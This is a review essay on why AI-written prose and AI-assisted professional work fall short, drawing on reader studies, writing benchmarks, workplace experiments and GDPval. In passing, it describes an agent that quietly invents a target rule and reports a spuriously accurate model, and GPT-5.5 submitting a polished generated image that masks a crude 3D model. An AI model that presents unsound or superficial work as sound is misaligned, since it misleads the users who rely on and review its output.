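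The Pageshift model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests, but Claude Opus 4.8 won three of them: making the opening situation clear, controlling the viewpoint and keeping a character's goal active. One of Pageshift's biggest leads was on leaving important questions open at the end of the chapter, a test its model passed 32% of the time and each rival passed less than 8% of the time. This fits the argument that assistants explain too much. But Pageshift designed the tests, and they measure how a chapter handles plot and information, not how well its sentences are written.

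The model also followed its own plans poorly. The first chapter scored 73.1% for following its plan, the second 65.4% and the last 50.8%. The decline was gradual but uneven, and one chapter scored as low as 37.2%. Zierstek and colleagues accept that this isn't good enough for reliable book-length writing.

Much of the user's request was lost before the later chapters. For original fiction, the model's short description of the book scored 93.7% for following the user's prompt, but the full plan scored 54.2% for following that description, and the first chapter scored 39.2% for following the full plan.

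The Pageshift model apparently keeps using the plan but doesn't carry it out reliably. Attention, the weight that a transformer gives to each earlier token, stayed fairly strong on the plan even in later chapters. By contrast, in the models that He and colleagues examined, attention to the instructions collapsed when the output stopped early or became repetitive.

The decline in Pageshift's model may be partly due to how it writes. It produces the plan and the whole book as one continuous text, so the plan gets further back in the text with every chapter. NSTAgent puts the outline and an up-to-date record into a fresh prompt each time. The two studies measured different things, so they don't prove that this difference explains the decline. Running Pageshift's model in a harness like NSTAgent would be a good way to find out.

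## Whether the prose itself is good

Short passages give a model little to lose track of, so testing them can separate the quality of the prose from the problems of length. If readers dislike those passages too, length can't be the main cause of their dislike.

### A blind test against trained writers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran such a test with passages of up to 450 words. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task from the same instructions, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain.

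Readers then saw pairs of unlabelled passages, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

In the second half of the study, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further. They made 30 versions, each trained on one living author's complete works, except the passages used in the test. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

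| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closer in style | 51% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues give the results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic. They divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, and the result is the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 1.87 therefore means that the AI won 58% of the time, and a ratio of 0.13, which they describe as an eightfold preference for human writing, means that it won about 27%. (The percentages in the first column come from this conversion.)

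When the AI was given only instructions, trained writers strongly preferred the 450-word passages written by humans, while general readers mildly preferred the AI ones. Surveys of editors and of the public could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same text. General readers also hardly agreed with each other about individual pairs. Their agreement on quality was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 among trained writers.

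After the models had extra training, both groups preferred the AI passages. The trained writers' preference on quality is the least certain result, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 63%. It is also based on only 30 AI passages, one from each fine-tuned model, and the researchers compared each with three human passages.

### What the reversal implies, and what it leaves open

Further training on a few books got GPT-4o to write prose that trained writers like without changing its architecture, so the earlier failure was not a limit of transformers. The fine-tuning and the writing cost a median of $81 per author, and models trained on more text did no better than models trained on less. At this length, the right training data fixed the problem without a new architecture or an increase in scale.

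The training also removed most signs of AI authorship. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Clichés were part of the difference, but they explained only about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the trained writers' choices. Adding two other measured features raised that to about a quarter, so most of what put the trained writers off remains unexplained.

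Imitating a short passage is much easier than writing a good book. The instructions already specified what happens in the passage, so the model didn't have to decide what was worth writing about. It also imitated a style that a gifted author had spent years developing. The human writers imitated the author's style too, but they worked from 20 samples, while the fine-tuned model was trained on everything the author had published. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the models of the time couldn't sustain plot and theme over thousands of words, and that raw output needs human editing before publication. Pageshift's model, which was also trained on published books, followed its plan less closely as the book went on.

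To support their findings, Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz in The New York Times in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. That is close to the 57% among general readers in their own study, but it isn't evidence about trained readers. They also cite reporting in The New Yorker that accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing. This shows that the imitations were convincing, but not necessarily that they were good.

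Readers might also judge the same passages differently if they knew who wrote them. To test this, Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, had 556 people and 13 AI models compare passages by the French novelist Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4, sometimes blind and sometimes with the author's name attached. Passages did better with a human byline. That is a good reason to give blind comparisons more weight than the opinions of people who know they are reading AI text.

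### Sentences that are hard to read

People often complain that the models of 2026 write sentences that are hard to follow. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) counted constructions that earlier experiments linked to slow or difficult reading. The table gives four of them, with examples from the models' output.

| Construction | Example | Why it can be difficult |
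|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "a first name he'd never hear anyone use" | The reader gets no signal that a clause has begun |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to reclassify the word |
| Thing doing what people or animals do | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The subject doesn't fit the verb's usual meaning |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | It may be unclear which noun describes which |

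They also measured the distance between grammatically linked words, such as a subject and its verb, and how often a model's text contained adjacent words that never appeared together in a large body of other text.

The samples came from nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and from five small open models. Each recent model held ten casual conversations and five programming sessions with a simulated user, and wrote 70 school essays. Clark and colleagues compared the conversations with film subtitles, the programming sessions with posts on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the essays with high-scoring work by American pupils aged roughly 11 to 18.

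In the essays, all nine recent models used more unusual word pairs than the human writers, and more often made a thing the subject of a verb that normally needs a person or animal. The human writers were schoolchildren, who probably use more common word pairs than professional writers do, so part of the difference may reflect their smaller vocabulary. The researchers had no separate human figures for these two features in the other settings. In conversation, most of the models also used longer grammatical links, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that".

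A second comparison avoids that problem. Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. If a construction becomes rarer after the round trip, the model could have expressed the same thing without it. Most constructions became rarer, especially in conversation and programming. Translation software tends to replace unusual wording with common wording in any text, which could exaggerate the effect. However, text from the small Llama models changed little when translated the same way, so the software can't explain the whole decline.

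Clark and colleagues measured what the models wrote and relied on earlier research for its effect on readers. They didn't test readers' comprehension or speed, so we can't tell from the study how much harder the texts are to read.

Clark and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code, together with limits on how much text a model can use, favours dense wording. Developers now train models heavily on these subjects, where the reward depends on a correct answer and not on whether it is enjoyable to read. Results from one family of small models, Olmo 3, fit this explanation. The effects were larger in the version trained to follow instructions than in the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and larger still in the reasoning version.

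To test the mechanism, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, to turn lists of facts into sentences, and deducted a small penalty λ for every token. Each fact had a short and a long wording, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". A second setting, β, discouraged the model from drifting away from its original habits. In theory, the best strategy multiplies the odds of the short wording by

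e^(λΔ/β),

where Δ is the number of tokens saved. With β at 0.04, saving a single token multiplies the odds by 1.3 at the weakest penalty they used and by 12 at the strongest. When β was zero, any penalty at all made the model drop "that" over 98% of the time.

The habit spread to similar phrases that the model hadn't practised, such as "so that", but mostly no further. In four unrelated choices between a short and a long wording, the model shifted towards the short one only once ("the old house's roof" for "the roof of the old house"), and only when β was zero. So a penalty on length can, unsurprisingly, make a model's grammar terser. The idea that training on mathematics and code caused the large models' odd metaphors and stacked nouns remains a reasonable guess.

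### Longer outlines and lower scores

If a model writes badly because it doesn't know what the user wants, a fuller brief should help. *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this across 1,302 Chinese writing tasks, from fiction and poetry to contracts and speeches. Some tasks gave the model an existing text with gaps to fill, some gave it an outline, and some gave it little more than a genre and a one-sentence summary.

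An LLM judge asked for an overall score may weigh plot heavily on one run and style on the next. Feng and colleagues therefore split the score into parts. LLMs mark content on coherence, logic, richness, and how the text opens and closes. Separate marks cover format and overall impression. Another LLM sets the weights for each task in advance, and ordinary arithmetic then combines the marks. If coherence, logic and richness each had a weight of 0.3 and the opening and ending together had 0.1, marks of 6, 5, 7 and 8 would give a content score of 6.2.

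The researchers checked the method against ratings from 36 people with backgrounds in writing, who rated texts by nine models on 221 of the tasks. The correlation was an impressive 0.93, compared with 0.89 for a plain average of the parts. Both figures measure only how well the nine models are ranked on average, so they don't show that the method can grade a single essay.

Longer outlines tended to get lower scores (correlation −0.44). Longer answers to those outlines also scored slightly lower (−0.18, which explains only about 3% of the variation), but longer answers in the gap-filling tasks scored higher (+0.38). So quality did not consistently fall with length, even within this one test.

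Feng and colleagues conclude that adding more information to the prompt doesn't produce nuanced writing. Their figures fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because they never gave a model the same task with both a short and a long outline. They derived the outlines from existing texts, and those for practical documents were about 50% longer than those for creative ones. Contracts, plans and regulations were also among the lowest-scoring genres, so the longer outlines may simply have been for harder documents.

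They also describe a clear drop from gap-filling to open writing, but their table shows this drop mainly in some models. GPT-4o's score fell from 6.60 when filling gaps to 5.61 when writing with an outline and 5.36 without one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.10, 6.15 and 6.06 on the same three tasks. Six of the ten models did better with an outline than when filling gaps. All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025.

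While preparing the test, the researchers had experts compare each original human text with versions by GPT-4o, GLM-4-Plus and Gemini 2.0 Flash and pick the best of the four. The experts chose the human text about 89% of the time. The researchers had already removed weaker human texts, so the models' versions were compared with good professional work.

### Why good prose is hard to train for

The journalist Jasmine Sun looked for the causes of LLMs' bad writing in *The Human Skill That Eludes AI*, an essay for The Atlantic based on interviews with researchers, authors and people who label training data. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, Sun (2026) reduces them to three: good writing is hard to evaluate, AI companies have other priorities, and good writing draws on life experience.

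Prose quality can't be checked mechanically, so developers depend on human graders or LLM judges, and both can reward the wrong things. One evaluator at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, told Sun that the job included counting exclamation marks to assess tone and grading fan fiction on its "factuality". LLM judges can be just as crude. When Feng and colleagues deleted up to three paragraphs or sentences from a text, a judge that devised its own criteria lowered the score by only 0.06 points out of ten. When they turned the text into a poem, the wrong genre, the score rose by 0.82, so training a model on that judge's scores could teach it bad habits.

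Sun thinks this may be the easiest of the three problems to solve, because companies can hire better judges. In a 2023 study that Sun describes, Chakrabarty had literary agents, professors and creative-writing students develop 14 criteria for short stories, such as whether a turn in the plot is both surprising and appropriate. Experts who applied the criteria blind largely agreed with each other. The trained writers in the 2025 study also agreed with each other much more than members of the public did. So expert taste is consistent enough to train on, at least in part, although expert judgments cost far more than running a program.

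The choice of raters matters because developers train assistants on people's preferences between answers. In *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that training for broad appeal leaves a model without a distinctive voice. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes the same process as a loss of diversity so severe that some models refused to write unrhymed poems. The blind test gives this argument some experimental support. General readers slightly preferred the prose that trained writers rejected, so a company that trained on the public's choices would push its model towards that prose.

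Assistants also learn manners that don't suit every kind of writing. The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat", which would ruin most fiction. The same voice can also weaken an argument. In an experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), heavy use of an LLM led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. Heavy users were also more likely to say the result wasn't in their own voice.

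Abdulhai and colleagues then had LLMs revise essays that people had written in 2021, before such tools were common. To measure the changes, they converted each essay to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Human revisions shifted these numbers slightly and in various directions. LLM revisions shifted them more and mostly in the same direction, even when the researchers asked only for corrected grammar. The numbers also depend on wording, so some of the shift may be a change of style, but someone who asks for corrected grammar presumably wants to keep the style too.

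Sun's other two reasons are harder to test. Companies do have more to gain from programming tools than from better short stories. That explains why they have put less effort into fiction, but we can't infer from it what more effort could achieve. Lack of experience is a more fundamental limit for some kinds of writing, because a model can't visit a town and notice something that nobody has written down. Better training wouldn't change that, though a reporter could visit and give the model the notes. Sun similarly uses Claude as an editor, with Sun's own criteria, and reports that it points out where the reporting is thin instead of inventing scenes.

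### Whether newer models write worse

In late 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator invited applications from companies that want to build models that write better. Its partner Jared Friedman wrote that LLMs had become worse at writing as they improved at code and mathematics, and that current models "sound more robotic than the models from 2024 and 2025". He called the problem structural, arguing that the rewards that improve code flatten style. *Is AI getting* worse *at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) reproduces the whole notice, which contains no measurements.

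Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* cites three professional writers who also concluded that LLMs write badly: Sun, the novelist Erik Hoel and the essayist Sam Kriss. Their view deserves some weight, since trained writers reached a similar one in blind readings. But it doesn't show that AI prose gets worse on more complex tasks.

In blind votes, however, recent models rank highest for creative writing. Arena (2026) runs a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On 22 November, its creative-writing ranking of 425 models had Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,525 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,521 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,518. If voters preferred the models of 2024, some of those should be at the top. The leading models are nearly level, since on the usual scale for such ratings, the 24 points between first and sixth place mean that the first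 would win about 53% of votes against the sixth.

Arena's voters are probably more like the general readers in the blind test than like the trained writers, so newer models could rank higher because the public likes their prose more, even if trained writers like it less. Testing Friedman's claim would require a blind comparison in which trained writers read prose from old and new models side by side.

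Clark and colleagues' word counts are only partial evidence, because they tested no older frontier models and so can't show a decline since 2024. But Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult constructions than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 measures, and the difference exceeded the margin of error on eight of them. Opus 5.5 is also a strong programmer, so skill at code doesn't require a convoluted style.

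Lambert complains of stagnation, more in long explanatory prose than in fiction. In Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook*, Lambert describes using AI throughout the work on a book about how developers train LLMs. GPT-5.5 Pro found subtle typos across a manuscript of 200 to 300 pages, and Claude was a useful editor. But when Lambert asked models for a whole chapter, the organisation was muddled and there were small conceptual errors, even though the sentences were often fine. Models wrote less than 1% of the book's explanatory sentences. This is one expert's experience, though few people have tested the models so thoroughly on a subject they know so well.

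Some of the weakness may come from how people ask. Lambert asked Claude Fable 5 for a great poem about a goldfish, and it made a minimal plan and wrote the poem straight out. Lambert suggests making a model work much longer on a text and get other models' opinions before it answers. That would take only a better harness, but Lambert doubts that harnesses and prompts will transform the results, and expects people to do most of the work on the best textbooks for another two to five years.

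## Specialist articles written by non-specialists with AI

Lambert could spot the conceptual errors in a model's draft chapter because the book was about Lambert's field. People who use AI for work outside their field may miss such errors and may not know which parts of a good draft to leave alone. The experiment behind the "GenAI wall" tested how much this lack of expertise matters.

### Seventy-eight employees, two tasks

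*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) studied employees of IG Group, a British online trading company whose web analysts write investing articles for its website. The experiment, designed with IG in 2024, involved 12 of these analysts, 26 marketing specialists with no experience of writing such articles, and 40 technology specialists, mostly software developers and data scientists.

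Participants planned an article's structure, keywords and main points, then wrote the article. The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own generative AI tool. IG executives graded the work from 1 to 5. They graded the articles on clarity and writing competence, using a scoring chart from IG's head of research, according to Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*. The averages below come from Rand and from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

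| Group | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 or 3.42 |

With AI, both groups of outsiders planned better than the analysts did without it. In writing, the marketing specialists came close to the analysts, but the technologists were about half a point behind. AI hardly changed the quality of the technologists' articles, though the two sources differ slightly on the scores. Harvard Business Review reports 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without, while Rand reports 3.42 with AI.

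Across all the groups, AI cut planning time from 63 minutes to 23 and writing time from 87 minutes to 22. If the technologists saved as much time as the others, they wrote articles of the same standard about four times as fast, which is a good result unless the aim was to replace the analysts.

The workplace publication Charter warns that the experiment had "a very small sample size". If half the analysts had AI, that half's average writing score comes from six articles. One more point on a single article would raise the average by 0.17, four times the gap between the analysts and the marketing specialists. The real difference between the two groups may therefore be larger than the measured one.

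Three groups are also too few to establish a "wall". The researchers ranked the groups by how far their work was from writing articles, but didn't measure how large those distances were. If developers are much further from the task than marketing specialists are, the same scores could fit a gradual decline with distance.

### Why AI didn't improve the technologists' writing

Vendraminelli and colleagues attribute the result to "knowledge distance", or how far a person's expertise is from the task. A plan follows a template, so an outsider can tell whether the AI's suggestions are sensible, but writing an article requires many small judgments about tone and emphasis, which people learn from experience.

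Interviews with the participants partly support this. According to Candelon and Bojinov, the marketing specialists could judge the AI's draft and refine it, but the technologists treated the article like technical documentation. They cut promotional language and the lines that invite readers to act, and made articles too short to rank well in search engines. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make the text sound more like marketing.

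Harvard Business Review, however, says that many technologists simply copied and pasted the AI's suggestions. Bojinov, one of the researchers, similarly told Charter that people working outside their field are "just performing at the baseline of the model".

If the technologists mostly pasted the AI's draft, it would have scored about 3.4 and the marketing specialists improved it to 3.9, so a good article needed somebody with relevant knowledge. If the technologists mostly made the draft worse by editing it, it would have scored more than 3.4 unedited, and they should have left it alone. Grades for unedited drafts would show which was more common, but none of these accounts reports any.

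Knowledge is also hard to separate from writing skill. Marketing specialists probably write more persuasive prose at work than developers do. Without AI, the two groups were equally poor at planning an article, which is odd if the marketing specialists knew much more about what makes an article work. Perhaps they were just better writers. Testing good writers from outside marketing, such as lawyers or news reporters, would help distinguish the two explanations.

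Another possible reason is that the developers made less effort, since they had little to gain from writing a good marketing article. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) suggests that when AI narrows the gap between weak and strong writers on simple tasks, much of the effect may come from "passive pasting", or submitting the AI's text almost unchanged. That would explain why all three groups got such similar grades for planning with AI. But if everyone had also pasted their articles, the article grades should have been similar too.

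### The consultants and the jagged frontier

An earlier and much larger experiment found that AI can make even specialists worse at their own work. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They used the April 2023 version of GPT-4 and first released their results that September. One group worked without AI, a second had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

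About half of the consultants did 18 small tasks involved in inventing and launching a new shoe, from brainstorming ideas to drafting a press release. Human graders gave an average of 4.4 out of 10 to consultants working without AI, 5.7 to those with GPT-4, and 5.9 to those who had GPT-4 and the added introduction. Consultants with AI also completed 12% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster.

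The weaker consultants seemed to gain more from AI. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that, among those given AI, the bottom half on an initial task improved by 31% and the top half by 11%. Some of this difference would probably have appeared without AI, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to score closer to the average on the next.

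The remaining consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Their spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in a set of interview notes changed the answer. The researchers had adjusted the case until GPT-4 got it wrong when given the instructions and all the material.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence, out of 10 |
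|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and introduction to prompting | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

If GPT-4 always recommended the wrong brand, and consultants who ignored its advice did as well as those without AI, then about one in six of the consultants with GPT-4 alone followed its advice, as did about three in ten of those who also had the introduction. The introduction may have made people trust the model more, but the evidence for a difference between the two AI groups is weak.

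A manager reading the recommendations would have had trouble spotting the bad ones. The graders who scored coherence didn't know which brand was correct, and they gave higher scores to the AI-assisted recommendations, right or wrong. By the study's estimates, a wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 scored about 7, and a correct one written without AI about 6.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it does harm a "jagged frontier", because it doesn't follow what people find difficult. They designed the shoe tasks and the brand case to be about equally complex, so greater complexity doesn't explain why GPT-4 failed only on the brand case. Knowledge distance doesn't explain the consultants' mistakes either, since the case was their own kind of work.

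The experiment doesn't show how common such failures are, because it included only one task of this kind, which the researchers had picked so that the model would fail. They also expect models to become capable of more tasks as they improve. A 2026 model might well solve the brand case.

### Data science with newer models

BCG's next experiment had more favourable results. In 2024, about 480 consultants each tried two of three technical tasks: writing Python code, building a predictive model, and checking statistical results produced by ChatGPT. BCG concluded that generative AI helps employees complete complex tasks beyond their current abilities. BCG has an interest in that conclusion because it advises companies on AI, but the result does suggest that outsiders can sometimes do specialist work with AI's help.

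People can complete a task without getting it right, though, as happened in a small study with a much newer model. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The participants included designers, product managers, engineers and data scientists. A large software company had used the same task in hiring.

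Participants were told in the instructions that the data didn't record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute. Without intervention, the agent typically made up a rule for who counted as leaving, based on columns of the data, and then trained a model to predict the result from the same columns. The model was at least 90% accurate, but only because it was reproducing the agent's own rule. Eleven of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model made this mistake.

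Novices more often handed decisions to the agent and pasted what it produced, while experts broke up the problem and checked its assumptions. Participants who delegated more completed more of the work, but more of it was invalid. Experts often ran out of time, so a manager who counted finished sections might have rated the novices higher. The study had 20 participants and a task chosen to provoke the error, so it offers hints about how people work with agents but can't be used to estimate how often they fail.

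The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes similar experiences in data-science challenges. Several teams reported that accepting the AI's approach uncritically lowered their scores. Some of the best teams worked out the problem themselves first and used the agent only to carry out their plan.

### How people respond to errors they can see

People might avoid such mistakes if they learned from an AI's failures which tasks not to give it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested 577 American adults with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each person watched it attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

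Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which paid 50 cents for each success. Someone who expected it to work half the time and didn't mind the risk should bid up to 25 cents.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid implied by the tool's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the tool's expected payoff, its success rate multiplied by the reward. People bid less after seeing more errors, but their bids fell by only 6 cents, while the expected payoff fell by 20. They may have disliked the risk or doubted their own ability to write the instructions, which would lower all the bids, but they don't seem to have distinguished sharply between a tool that worked 90% of the time and one that worked half the time.

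The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected easy errors to discourage people more, because a tool that fails at something easy seems less predictable. Easy errors did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more. In a follow-up analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, but other people showed no such difference.

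So most people treated a failure on an easy task much like a failure on a hard one. That is reasonable for judging how often the tool fails, but on a jagged frontier people also need to know where it fails. An average over all the new diagrams can't show whether participants had learned to bid less on the kind that had gone wrong. They also saw every error, whereas the consultants had no sign that GPT-4 had chosen the wrong brand.

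### A cliff in the model or in what the user gets

The tests on puzzles, documents and stories varied the task or the model, but the IG experiment also varied the user. All the employees with AI had the same tool and assignment, so their results differed because of differences between the people. If quality collapses in this case, it is because people can get less from the model as the work moves away from what they know.

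A better model would improve an article that a developer pastes in unchanged, but it wouldn't necessarily help a developer who cuts the best parts. The age of IG's tool therefore matters most if the technologists mainly pasted its output unchanged.

Evidence on whether people benefit from better models is mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of 13 models, old and new. Access to a model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 out of 7, and each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Without human help, models trained with more computing power produced better work, but people using them got no better grades than people using weaker models.

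These people were working in their own professions, so a lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation. Merali suggests that users settle for a fixed standard. The payment scheme may have encouraged this, since a grade of 5 doubled their pay and higher grades earned nothing more. But the average grade was well below 5, so if people stopped because they thought their work was good enough, many of them misjudged it.

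This doesn't hold for every profession. In an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, Merali (2024) found that a tenfold increase in a model's training compute raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others. Perhaps this is because a better translation can be used as is, but someone still has to adapt a better business report to the client.

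Companies that run such experiments could learn more by having the same graders mark the AI's unedited work, as researchers do when they compare AI working alone with professionals. If a developer's edited article scored lower than the AI's draft, submitting the draft or asking someone in marketing to edit it would make more sense than developing a new kind of model.

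## Work products judged against professionals

A few tests compare AI working alone with people doing their own jobs. In the best known, OpenAI's GDPval, experts now judge the top models' work to be at least as good as a professional's more than 80% of the time. But the same models fail most tasks in other tests of professional work.

### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants, nurses and film editors. These are the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP.

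Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished product for each. The tasks take a person about seven hours on average. In an example from the *GDPval* poster at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a guide to managing reservations.

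People grade work on 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. An expert in the occupation reads the request and ranks the professional's work and the model's without knowing which is which. One comparison takes over an hour. Each model attempts each task three times, and three experts grade each attempt. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

The blinding wasn't perfect, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Graders also had different tastes, and any two agreed only 71% of the time.

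### From 47.6% to 84.9%

Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original tests, with 47.6%. The poster reported a higher top score of about 74%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

A score of 50% is slightly below parity, because ties count in the model's favour. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win or tie 57% of their comparisons. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, break down the 74% scored by GPT-5.2 Pro into 60% wins and 14% ties, so that model won more than twice as often as it lost.

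Patwardhan and colleagues describe the progress of OpenAI's models as roughly linear over time. Scores can't exceed 100%, so that trend can't last long, and the small step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 may be an early sign of levelling off. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) also found gradual progress in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They collected over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and saw little sign of models suddenly mastering one narrow group of tasks after another. A high win rate can still hide serious failures. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine a sample of the work on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. The experts called nearly half of it acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and preferred the model's version in 23% of cases. They judged about 29% unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic,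 such as a wrong diagnosis.

Someone has to find those failures, and that uses up much of the time the model saves. If an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the job when it isn't good enough, the average time per task is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's working time, R is the time for the review, w is the model's win rate and H is the time to do the job by hand. A review took 109 minutes on average and the job itself took 404. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the total comes to 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With a success rate of 85% and the other figures unchanged, it would be 2.3 times as fast.

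Models did worse when the finished product was plain text. GPT-5 did best on those tasks, but win rates were still low. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) notes that over 80% of the requested files are PDF, Excel or "other", and suggests that graders may prefer neat layout even when the content is no better. That may be true of Claude, which did best on appearance. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and its win rate rose by five percentage points when the researchers told it to check images of its finished pages, among other things.

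### Rankings that leave out the professionals

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a variant called GDPval-AA. According to its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, every model works in the same harness, with a command line and web access, and a judge then compares the models' work blind, two at a time. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham noted that the judge was an LLM, Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, which, like Arena's, predict how often one model will beat another.

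In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856, so the top three were level within the margin of error. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1,600 points, which means Opus 5.5 should beat that model about 82% of the time. The comparisons include no professional's work, so the ratings don't measure how often Opus 5.5, or any other model, would beat a professional.

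A newer model can also be rated lower than an older one. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning Sol would win about 56% of their comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have rated lower only because it did less work on each task.

Surge AI's *Benchmarks* include a similar ranking for prose, called Hemingway-bench, in which professional writers judge creative, business and everyday writing. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, has 954 points, GPT-5.5 1,035 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,057. For the period since late 2025, these scores are good evidence against Y Combinator's complaint that models have become worse at writing. But this ranking contains no human writing either.

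### Whole freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* compares AI agents with professionals on 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, including product animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. The agent receives the client's brief and files. Human reviewers then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as meeting the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

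When the test came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Only part of the rise is due to better models. The first agents had an hour per project, while the newest had up to 24 hours, more software and a second agent to criticise their work.

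One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that came with it was crude and had no surface textures, which you notice only if you open the 3D file.

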